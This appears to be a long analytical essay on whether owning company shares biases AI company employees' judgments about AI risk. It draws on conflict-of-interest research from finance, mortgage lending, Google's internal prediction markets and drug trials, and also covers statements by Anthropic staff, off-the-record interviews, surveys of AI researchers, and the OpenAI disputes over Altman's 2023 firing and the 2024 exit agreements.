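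Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would rid lawyers of the bias. A lawyer would have to lose many cases before blaming her own judgement instead of unfair judges, and even then, knowing about the bias may not reduce it. AI researchers get quick feedback on some questions, such as whether a model can complete a task, and may learn to judge those well. They get almost no feedback on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. All four experiments asked about matters on which reasonable people disagree, so a financial stake is more likely to affect a researcher's view of what a strange test result means than her count of how often it occurred.

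AI employees have an incentive to be accurate that no experiment could offer, because a mistake might kill them. That incentive may not prevent bias, since a person has to notice a danger before she can weigh it against the value of her shares. The students who guessed the judge's award also had an incentive to be accurate, and their guesses still favoured their own side.

An AI company employee without shares may still be biased, because she has colleagues she likes and may believe in the company's mission, much as an agent on a flat fee still has a client to help. If she and a colleague with $10 million of equity judged a model equally safe, their agreement would not show that either was unbiased. A fairer comparison would include people outside the company who had seen the same evidence.

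## Studies of shareholding staff in other industries

In the experiments, researchers could afford to hand out stakes at random because the stakes were small. Employees can have far more to gain or lose, but their shares aren't assigned at random. A company that pays heavily in options may differ from other companies in many ways, and an employee may hold a lot of shares because she was already optimistic. A link between stakes and behaviour in a real workplace can therefore have causes other than the stakes themselves, and none of the studies below rules out all of them.

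### Options and whistleblowing

When a company exaggerates its profits, its share price usually rises, and so does the value of its employees' options. An employee with options who exposes the false accounts therefore loses part of her own pay. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies use options to keep ordinary staff quiet.

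One study covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. While the alleged misreporting went undiscovered, these companies' option grants to ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at control companies, according to the finance magazine CFO. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller increase of 14%, possibly because it compared the same companies' grants in different years, and a 32% fall afterwards.

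The gap in whistleblowing was larger. According to Posner (2016), who writes for the law firm Cooley, option grants during the misreporting averaged 1.37% of shares where an employee went to regulators or the press and 2.44% where nobody did. In a $1 billion company with 1,000 ordinary employees, each employee would have options on $13,700 of shares in the first case and $24,400 in the second. Both amounts are far less than the $42.9 million that the average Anthropic employee had at the listing.

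In a published discussion of the study, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and thinks other explanations remain possible. Young companies short of cash often pay staff in options, and they may be more tempted to exaggerate their profits. Company size could explain part of the whistleblowing gap, because a large company tends to grant a smaller percentage of its shares and has more employees who might speak up. Some employees may have reported their employer because they were angry at being granted so little.

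The sample also contains only companies that somebody accused. If options are very good at keeping staff quiet, the cases where they worked best never came to light, and the study understates the effect.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* that companies that increased their staff's options also did more to manage their reported earnings, mainly by changing real business decisions. A company might put off maintenance until the next financial year, for example. The study tested two alternative explanations from related research, a shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, and neither accounted for the link. It was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, which suggests that outside scrutiny can offset some of the incentive.

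Owning shares might also lead employees to speak up sooner, since a fraud that gets out of control can ruin the company's owners. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument and recent findings that contradict it, including those of Call and colleagues. The argument is strongest for employees who can't sell until the truth is likely to have come out, because someone who can sell next month may do better by keeping quiet until then.

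### Mortgage bankers and their own homes

Employees who keep quiet about fraud know or suspect that something is wrong. Before the US housing crash of 2007–2009, by contrast, people who profited from a dangerous business may have sincerely thought it was safe. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this possibility in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at what mortgage bankers did with their own homes.

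Cheng and colleagues took 400 names from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitisation, the business of packaging loans into securities that investors can buy. Most were middle managers who created, sold or bought mortgage securities. The researchers used public records to trace every home these people owned between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

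A banker's own home served much the same purpose as the private valuations in the laboratory. She might praise mortgages at work because her bonus depended on doing so, but she would gain nothing by overpaying for her own house. If she had known a crash was coming, she would probably have sold her home, or at least avoided buying one.

| | Securitisation staff | Share analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
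| Second or more expensive homes bought in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold and not replaced in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Average income of people buying homes, 2004–2006 | $339,000 | $418,000 | $174,000 |

In 2005, the securitisation staff bought 6.8 more second or more expensive homes per 100 owners than the analysts did, after adjustment for age and for owning several homes, which is the opposite of what insiders with a warning would do. The difference from the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Over the whole period, the securitisation staff had an estimated return 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', partly because they bought and sold at worse times.

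People who issued or sold mortgage securities did worse when trading their own homes than people who invested in those securities. Compared with keeping the homes they had owned in 2000, the sellers' trades cost them 6 percentage points more than the investors' trades did. One would expect the opposite if the sellers had known that their products were bad.

Larger bonuses are another possible explanation for the purchases. Among home buyers, average income was 37% higher during the boom than before it for securitisation staff and 16% higher for analysts. But people who expected the boom to end should have bought cheaper homes relative to their current income. Instead, the average ratio of price to income among securitisation staff rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4. Many of them also sold their boom-time homes soon afterwards, so they probably hadn't planned for a fall in income.

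Differences between employers don't seem to explain the result either. Cheng and colleagues found that securitisation staff still bought more than analysts at the same 19 firms in several years, though the gap was small and uncertain in 2004–2005. Selection is harder to rule out. People who believed that house prices would keep rising may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business, which would produce the same pattern even if the job didn't change anyone's mind.

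The study also compares people by job, not by how many shares they held in their employer. The bankers were not subprime borrowers themselves, so their homes are weak evidence of how they judged the riskiest loans, and some may have protected themselves with investments missing from the records. Cheng and colleagues also allow that a rational person with the same information might not have foreseen the crash.

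Even so, the result weakens the common defence that AI employees would not build something they thought might kill them. The bankers put their own money into a market that was about to collapse, so their optimism was sincere but mistaken.

### Betting on Google's own projects

Sincere optimism is easier to measure when people bet on questions with clear answers. From 2005 to 2007, Google ran internal prediction markets in which any employee could bet on whether the company would meet its goals. A typical contract paid 1 unit of play money if a project finished on time and nothing if it was late, so a price of 0.70 meant traders put the chance of finishing on time at about 70%. Employees used their winnings to buy raffle tickets for prizes worth a total of $10,000 a quarter.

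Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed the bets of 1,465 Google employees. On average, contracts on the best outcome for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Contracts on meeting deadlines were overpriced by about 24 points, so if traders put the chance of finishing on time at 70%, the true figure was closer to 46%. Traders were not significantly too optimistic about demand for Google's products, and they were too pessimistic about outside news by about 11 points.

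Share ownership is only one possible cause of the optimism. People who worked on a project, and their friends, bet more optimistically on it than other colleagues did, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to impress management. Not all bets were optimistic, however. After traders had correctly bet that Google would keep failing to fill a senior post, an executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans for the post and filled it that quarter.

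New employees were also more optimistic. They generally had fewer shares than longer-serving colleagues, so the size of their stake is unlikely to be the reason. Most came straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned that Google's deadlines were targets rather than forecasts. Optimists may also have been keener to join.

Opinions may also have spread between colleagues. In an earlier analysis of the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets. An employee with few shares could therefore pick up the optimism of a neighbour with many.

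The best evidence that owning shares affects employees' judgment comes from how Google's internal prediction markets responded to its share price. After the share price rose 2%, employees traded contracts on good outcomes at prices 3 to 4 percentage points higher, and the effect disappeared within about two days. News about the company's prospects should have had a longer effect, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the change to mood.

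*Stock Compensation and Employee Attention* examined whether Google employees with larger stock grants reacted more strongly to changes in the share price. Google discouraged staff from watching the price, and reportedly fined anyone it caught doing so the price of one share. But in a 2006 survey, employees with large grants were more satisfied with their jobs when the price had just risen, while those with small grants were, if anything, less satisfied. Interviewers were also harsher on days when the price rose. A typical rise cut an engineering candidate's chance of passing an interview round by about 0.8 percentage points, and the effect was larger when the interviewers had bigger grants.

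Cowgill and Zitzewitz found little sign that Google gave larger grants to people who were already more emotional. People with large grants reacted more to Google's share price but not to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test showed no meaningful link between emotional stability and grant size. However, Google did not assign the grants at random, and the effects were small. Employees went home about two and a half minutes earlier on a day when the share price rose by a typical amount. The study shows that owning shares can affect how staff feel and make judgments from day to day, but not that it causes lasting errors about risk.

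The optimism among Google's traders had largely gone by the end of the period, because experienced traders bet against it and people who kept losing tended to drop out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found almost no optimism at Koch Industries, a privately owned manufacturer. But Koch's 57 traders were hand-picked experts betting on things like oil prices, which they could not influence, so this does not necessarily show that staff without listed shares are less biased.

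### Drug trials run by shareholders

An employee who tests her own AI company's model is perhaps most like a medical researcher who owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing. Both produce evidence that other people rely on, and both may gain if the results are favorable.

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, studied a random sample of 195 drug trials. According to Medical Brief, the odds of a positive result, adjusted for who paid for the trial, were 3.57 times as high when the lead researchers had a financial tie to the drug's manufacturer. If half of the trials without ties had positive results, that ratio would mean about 78% of the trials with ties did, though the true figure could plausibly be from 63% to 89%. Adjusting for sample size, study design and other features of the trials made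 little difference.

*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) separated different kinds of financial ties, such as shares, travel expenses and speaking fees, in 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 trials, at least one author owned shares in the company that funded the work, and 75% of those trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 40% of the other 428.

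After adjustment for funding and other ties, studies whose authors held shares still had 3.5 times the odds of a favourable result. Personal fees and employment by the company were not significantly associated with favourable results. This may be because shares gain value if the drug works, while researchers usually keep their fees whatever the result.

The adjustment may not have properly separated these influences, though. Companies fully funded 74 of the 81 trials with shareholding authors, and most company-funded trials had employees among their authors. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution for this reason. Companies that pay in shares may also be better at choosing which drugs to test. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if researchers buy or keep shares because early results look promising.

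*The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017), an editorial on the research by Ahn and colleagues, notes that earlier studies of trial authors' financial ties had conflicting results, possibly in part because of company funding. Salomeh Keyhani, one of Ahn's co-authors, told Wood (*Conflicting Results*) that their study could not prove cause and effect, but that it would be "naive" to think money had no influence.

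A favourable result may also be correct. Neither study checked whether the drugs later worked less well than the trials had suggested. To show bias, researchers would need to find that repeat trials confirmed shareholders' results less often than other people's.

Medical researchers can study the question because journals require authors to declare their interests. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, lists shares and options among the ties to disclose. No equivalent public record exists for the people who test AI models.

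### What companies gain from staff ownership

Economists have also studied the benefits of staff ownership. About 28% of private-sector workers in the United States had some form of equity pay in 2014, so economists can compare many companies, most of which have never misreported their accounts.

On average, companies with staff ownership perform slightly better than others. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) combined 102 samples covering about 57,000 companies and found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in performance between companies. Part of the correlation could be reverse causation, because successful companies can more easily persuade staff to accept shares.

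Kim and Ouimet (2014) studied US companies that set up employee share plans. Plans covering less than 5% of a company's shares raised productivity at companies with a moderate number of employees, and both staff and shareholders benefited. The gains were weaker at companies with many employees, as the free-rider problem would predict. Larger plans had little effect on average, often because the company had set them up to save cash or fend off a takeover. Anthropic's outstanding options and RSUs cover about 21% of its outstanding shares, far above the 5% limit under which Kim and Ouimet saw the clearest gains.

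Shares also help to keep staff, at least for a while. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) found that fewer employees left in the years after a large, company-wide grant of options. They tested whether the grants were the cause using unexpected changes in the value of unvested options, which makes selection a less likely explanation. But in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen, so the options mostly delayed departures.

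It is less clear that owning shares makes people protect a company's long-term health. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the 2008 financial crisis, and may have done worse. Those executives had not sold their shares beforehand, and lost huge sums. Riskier banks might have attracted bolder executives, but the losses still show that people with large stakes can miss a danger to the company. Ordinary employees also lost money at Lehman Brothers, where staff owned a large part of the bank when it collapsed.

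### When nobody can check the forecast

All of these researchers could eventually compare beliefs or reports with outcomes. Courts and regulators examined the accounts, Google's projects finished on time or late, and house prices in 20 large US cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. But a banker who warned of a crash in 2004 would have looked wrong for about three years.

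Forecasts of severe AI risk may never get such a test. If a catastrophe caused human extinction, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Even years without a catastrophe may not settle the disagreement. Suppose one employee thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year and another thinks it is 10%. The first estimate implies a 95% chance of five years without one, and the second implies 59%. Five such years would therefore favour the first estimate by only about 1.6 to 1, which is far too weak to show who is right.

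Google's staff became less biased only after making many bets whose results became known. Similar practice on short-term questions about AI might make employees more careful about the larger questions, but there is no evidence yet that it would.

Managers may not welcome the practice either. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted an internal prediction market after it had forecast problems with a project. One of those projects later became a well-known failure.

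## What AI company employees say about their own stakes

Even if outcomes can't show whether employees who hold shares misjudge the risks, researchers can ask them. Their answers are good evidence of the reasons they consciously weigh, but poor evidence of how strongly money influences them. In Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment, for example, the agents noticed only a small part of their own bias.

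According to Fore, who cites Axios, Anthropic interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered honestly and said they would not be happy. Others may be less frank, since their answer could keep them from being hired, and some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to help them get the job.

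### A new employee who took the shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent years studying existential risk from AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He left at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a public post explaining the move, he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

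A reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that a basic precaution in a job like his is to make sure you won't lose huge sums if you conclude that a model is unsafe to train further or release.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could bias his judgement of the evidence, or he could judge the evidence correctly and still put shareholders' interests above the world's. He thought refusing the equity would do much to solve this and would also show outsiders that he did not have this bias. But it would not remove every financial pressure, because an employee paid only in cash may still keep quiet to protect her salary.

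He weighed this against what the money could do. He could donate it, or use it for security, the freedom to change careers, his own projects, his family and perhaps raising children. He said he gave weight to his own interests as well as altruistic ones. His provisional plan was to accept the equity, keep thinking about the decision, and give the equity up later if his role or the wider situation changed. In the meantime, he would try to live so that he would be financially comfortable if he quit or the shares lost their value.

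Carlsmith's list of motives is believable, because someone who wanted to look good would have mentioned only the donations. His plan to decide later is the weak point, because he would be judging his own conflict of interest after the shares had vested and perhaps risen in value, and after months or years among colleagues who also owned them. Keeping his living costs low helps partly, since he could afford to leave, but he would still lose money by doing so.

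### An employee who says the shares make no difference

Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their equity to charity, replied to the same reader that they thought the shares had almost no effect on their decisions. When they argued inside the company for something that would cost it money, they did not notice the equity influencing them, and they were not sure they had ever thought about it at such a moment. They also said that someone really motivated by equity would put more effort into reducing their tax bill.

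They argue that refusing shares would barely reduce an employee's charitable interest in a high share price if her colleagues plan to donate much more than she does to causes she supports. Suppose she plans to give $10 million of shares to these causes, and her colleagues plan to give $1 billion. If the share price falls 10%, the causes lose $101 million, only $1 million of it from her own gift. If she had refused her shares, the causes would still lose $100 million, so she would still have about 99% of her charitable reason to want a high share price.

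The argument holds only for the money she intends to give away. If she also has $10 million of shares for herself, the same fall costs her $1 million that she would not have lost without them. The argument also suggests that the conflict of interest is harder to remove than Carlsmith's critic assumed. An employee who refuses all equity or pledges every share may still want the company to prosper because her favourite charities depend on her colleagues' wealth.

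Another reader objected that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to suspect such an influence, and said that many other things also biased them, including their friends, a stable and prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. They thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity did.

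The company valuation experiment gives this some support, because agents on a flat fee were about as biased as agents who gained from the price. But an employee's friends and colleagues are not a separate influence if most of them own shares too. At Google, people who sat near each other made similar bets, so optimism that began with one person's shares could have reached a neighbour who had none. One commenter concluded instead from the employee's list that AI company staff should turn down the equity and also plan how to deal with their friends' influence.

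A company could check the claim about arguing for costly measures by comparing its employees' written advice on past releases with the size of their stakes at the time. No AI company has published such a comparison.

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has made a similar argument about the shares of his wife, Daniela Amodei, the company's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) said that he would pause AI development if it were up to him. He believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect, but he did not expect this to reassure everyone. He also gave reasons why his wife had no immediate plan to sell or donate all of it. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important votes, and that he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran even if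 she owned no shares.

Researchers can sometimes compare people's financial decisions with what they say, as Cheng and colleagues did with mortgage bankers. Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), relaying foreign press reports, quotes wealth advisers as saying that many Anthropic employees express great confidence in the company but want to turn their shares into cash soon. Their confidence may still be sincere, because a person who expects the price to rise may not want her family's future to depend on one volatile stock.

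### Interviews off the record

Carlsmith and the others were writing in public, where colleagues and employers could read it. The journalist Jasmine Sun tried to remove that pressure by interviewing researchers from frontier AI companies off the record. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that she spoke to each of them individually for an hour and asked for their broad views on AI. Some were friends or acquaintances and others were strangers. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all of them said they had no idea.

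Sun found that many of these researchers expected AI to destroy large numbers of jobs within a few years, and that it was not unusual for them to put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10%. When she asked why they were building it anyway, the most common answer was probably that a good outcome would be worth the risk, because AI could cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from unpleasant work. Many also thought that rivals would build it even if their own company dropped out, so they might as well stay, try to make the technology safer, and secure a share of the proceeds.

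In these accounts, money doesn't seem to have made employees think AI is safe. They describe serious dangers and take the job anyway. If their stake influences them, it may affect what they do more than what they believe. Believing that refusing the shares would change nothing also removes the usual reason to refuse them, since the employee would give up a fortune without benefiting anyone.

Sun spent two and a half months on her essay for the New York Times and interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists, according to her follow-up, *notes on AI, labor, and China*. Sun (2026) says in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that people in the industry were more worried in private about jobs but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic".

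The difference between private and public answers resembles the strategic bias that researchers test for in experiments, but equity is only one possible cause. Sun's sources also told her that their employers restrict what they can say, and those restrictions would apply equally to an employee with no shares. An OpenAI employee told her that Chris Lehane, who leads the company's global affairs team, would not release research about a problem until the company had a solution. Lehane said he wanted the team's economists to inform good policy rather than do "niche" academic work.

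The interviews are also limited because Sun did not choose people at random and reports impressions ("most", "almost everyone") instead of counts. She worked in the technology industry for four years and has many friends there, which may have made people franker with her but also affected whom she met. Nobody else can check conversations that were off the record. She does not report asking how much equity each person held, so her interviews cannot show whether people with larger stakes gave different answers.

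Sun's sources also talk about money differently when they discuss other people. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her that technology workers feel there will be few chances to make money in future, and that some take AI jobs they find distasteful. He was describing the industry, not himself. In the lawsuit experiments, people expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. Employees may therefore underestimate how much money affects them, but their guesses about colleagues may also be wrong.

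### The "permanent underclass"

Some of the people Sun met wanted a stake because they feared what would happen to anyone without one. The theory of a "permanent underclass" holds that AI and robots will eventually do all work better and more cheaply than people. Wages would then disappear, and those who already owned capital could use machines to make more of it. Everyone else would be stuck in poverty for good, so people have only a few years left to become rich.

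Sun told Truex in the interview *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* that the phrase "permanent underclass" is partly a meme and that most people in Silicon Valley don't sincerely believe its strongest form. But she often heard people in their twenties give it as a reason for taking a job. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to join AI companies. Sun has also seen many independent writers and policy specialists take such jobs. Through these moves, people who might have criticized the companies from outside become employees and usually shareholders.

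An employee's stake can feel larger than its dollar value if she believes that AI will soon end her career. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year, owns $2 million of her employer's shares and expects to work for another 30 years. Ignoring interest and pay rises, she expects to earn $9 million in salary, so the shares are 18% of her expected total. If she comes to think that AI will end her career in three years, she expects only $900,000 in salary, and the same shares are 69% of the total. A fall in the share price would then take a much larger part of what she expects to have. As in Chen's model of AI shares as insurance, she may want to keep the shares out of fear of AI rather than trust in it.

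She may be wrong about her career. Sun writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass, and City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* also says one is not coming. Sun thinks that people in the industry overestimate how easily AI will replace other workers because they generalise from programming. Programmers, unlike people in most jobs, can give an AI model everything it needs on a computer and quickly test whether the result works. If so, this is an honest mistake that people who own no AI shares could also make.

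### Surveys of company and university researchers

Interviews can uncover reasons, but they can't show how common each one is. Several surveys have compared AI researchers at companies with those at universities. Two of the largest are a 2023 survey of 2,778 people by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and a 2024 survey of 4,260 by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), *What are AI researchers worried about?*

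| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 survey (median answers)** | | |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that human-level AI turns out "extremely good" | 12.75% | 10% |
| Chance that it turns out "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| **2024 survey (share of respondents)** | | |
| Worry most about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Worry most about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Worry most about the environment | 0% | 2% |

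In 2023, company researchers were slightly more hopeful about AI than other respondents, but no less worried about extinction. In 2024, they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, as one would expect if their employers' interests influenced them. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, which is hard to explain by an interest in the share price. About 3% of all respondents named existential risk as their main worry.

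Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 experts and found that those at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also grouped participants by type of work, but it had too few (111) to reliably compare safety researchers, academics and people in industry.

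None of these surveys appears to have asked whether respondents owned shares in an AI company. They also reached few people with stakes like those of Anthropic or OpenAI employees. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 980 or so worked in companies and government across dozens of countries. Most companies that employ AI researchers are not frontier AI companies, and a data scientist at a supermarket may have no equity.

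Low response rates add more uncertainty. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. They analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. People with strong views, or with permission from their employer, may have been more likely to finish.

Survey answers can depend far more on who responds than on where they work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a similar question about extinction or permanent loss of human control. The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the wording and date also differed, but this gap was far larger than any between companies and universities in the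 earlier survey.

Even a large gap in views between company and university researchers would not show that money caused it. People who think AI development is reckless may choose to stay at a university. Company researchers may also know more, because they work with models that outsiders have not seen. Academics face pressures of their own. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics described a culture of scepticism that grew out of decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and a review process that rewards criticism. Researchers at frontier AI companies said that they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that senior staff encouraged these discussions.

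The lack of a gap does not show that money has no effect either. Suppose inside knowledge would raise a company researcher's estimate of the risk from 5% to 10%, and her shares lead her to halve it. She would answer 5%, the same as a university researcher with neither the knowledge nor the shares. A more useful survey would compare people in similar jobs at the same company who hold different amounts of equity, and be repeated with the same people after a share sale.

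### Warnings as marketing

Many sceptics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI because it makes their products sound powerful, contrary to the assumption so far that a stake makes people play down the risks. For example, a statement such as "Our next model could do half of all entry-level office work" would worry a new graduate, but an investor could read it as a sales forecast. Some participants in the study of AI research automation said that frontier AI companies have a reason to overstate what their models can do because the companies answer to investors.

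Sun thinks the warnings about jobs were sincere. She told Truex that Dario Amodei's predictions of mass unemployment among office workers did not make anyone like Anthropic more. She also noted that Amodei and Sam Altman had softened their language as their companies prepared to go public. If the warnings had been marketing, she argues, they would not have softened them just when they needed investors.

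But companies try to win over different audiences at different times. Sun told 80,000 Hours that for their first five years the AI companies mainly addressed potential recruits and investors, and that an executive who did not care about safety might pretend to because good researchers cared about it. Later the companies had to reassure voters, customers and ordinary shareholders. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in *AI's permanent underclass problem*, called the industry's alarming message "a bad sales pitch" and saw the later reassurance as a change of pitch. Executives who sound less alarmed before a stock market listing could therefore be hiding sincere concern or dropping a sales message that had stopped working.

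Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies describe serious risks in such documents partly because investors can sue them over omissions, so Anthropic would probably have included the warning whether or not its executives believed it.

A better clue is whether the speaker's advice would cost the company money if people followed it. Saying that AI is powerful and dangerous may help sales, but a ban on building more powerful models would hurt them. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global prohibition on developing superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely, and Karnofsky said he would pause development. Advice like this is harder to dismiss as advertising, although a shareholder risks little money by giving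 it if she is confident no government will follow it.

Owning shares may make an employee's warning more credible to some listeners and less credible to others. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, one commenter thought that people who speak to the public should have as few conflicts as possible, because outsiders can't easily tell what is good for the company and often assume that talk of extinction helps it. The same commenter suggested that an employee with shares might be more persuasive inside the company, since she could tell her colleagues that the delay she wanted would cost her money too.

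Sun's editors almost always ask her whether claims about AI are "just marketing", according to Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours. To find out, Sun asks people with different interests, including academics, independent experts and politicians from both parties. When many of them agree with the companies, as on the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, she thinks the danger is probably not hype. This method tests whether a warning is true, which matters more to the public than why an employee gave it. It works less well for dangers that only employees have seen, because outsiders can't yet check them.

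## Disputes in which staff equity and safety concerns met

When a company splits over leadership or safety, employees have to act, and outsiders can compare what they do with what they stood to gain. Several such disputes have occurred since 2023, mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic. In nearly all of them, more than one motive could explain what people did.

### The letter for Sam Altman's return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, which valued the company at about $86 billion and could have closed the next month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). By the next day, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fail or the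 price to drop, The Information reported in an article carried by The Loadstar.

Within days, at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed a letter that attacked the board's competence and threatened to quit unless Altman came back, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them all. Altman returned late on Tuesday, and much of the board resigned. The share sale was then set to proceed, for up to $1 billion of stock or possibly more, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current employees had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, though former employees and investors could sell too.

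Staff had a good financial reason to sign the threat to quit. Suppose an employee had $2 million of vested units at the sale price. If Altman returned, she would keep the $2 million. If he stayed away and some of her colleagues left, the units might be worth $1 million, and if everyone moved to Microsoft, they might be worth almost nothing. She would therefore do best financially to sign and hope she never had to quit. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which retells interviews by Business Insider, describes a similar attitude among staff, who did not want to join Microsoft, partly because they might lose money.

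But they also thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic. Someone who didn't care about money and only wanted to keep working with the same people would also have signed.

The pending sale can't have been everyone's reason for signing the letter. OpenAI's units began vesting only after an employee's first year. If 200 of the 770 employees had joined in the past year, and all 45 people who didn't sign were among them, 155 newcomers signed with nothing to sell in December. They did have unvested units, so they may have been worried about the company's long-term value. Peer pressure probably mattered too. Once several hundred people had signed, one more name made little difference to the board, but colleagues would notice if someone's was missing.

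The board never gave staff a specific safety warning to weigh against their shares, so the claim sometimes made that they chose money over safety is hard to support. Even some people with doubts about Altman signed the letter, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyers used testimony from both of them in court that year to attack Altman's credibility.

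Fear that the company would fall apart is the motive that fits the widest range of signers. Employees with equity stood to lose more money if it did, but those without any would have had reason to fear it too.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Six months later, OpenAI staff learned that they could lose even vested equity if they left and refused to promise never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts Vox's report of 17 May 2024 that the promise lasted for life and that departing employees could not acknowledge that it existed.

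The threat came from two documents together. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed employees' units, and OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees a release form.

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Units contract, 7.5(c) | OpenAI cancels all of a leaver's units unless she signs a "general release" within 60 days |
| Release, paragraph 1(a) | In return for signing, she keeps her vested units |
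| Release, paragraph 14 | She makes no disparaging statements to anyone that are likely to harm OpenAI's reputation |
| Release, paragraph 10 | She keeps the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
| Release, paragraph 11 | If OpenAI proves a breach, it can take back the units and claim its legal costs |
| Release, paragraph 24 | The form becomes void if she does not sign within seven days |
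| Units contract, 7.9 | OpenAI decides who may sell units in a tender offer |

Clause 7.5(c) let OpenAI decide what counted as an acceptable general release, and OpenAI wrote the non-disparagement promise into the form. An employee who refused to make that promise could not sign the form and would therefore lose her units. A new recruit who noticed the clause might have thought little of it, because a general release is normally just a promise not to sue over past events.

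Suppose a researcher with $2 million of vested units left on 1 March and received the form that day. She would have until 8 March to sign it. If she did not sign and OpenAI offered her no other form, her units would fall to zero on 30 April. If she signed and then published a critical article three years later, OpenAI could try to recover the units under paragraph 11. Paragraph 14 had no end date and did not exempt true statements.

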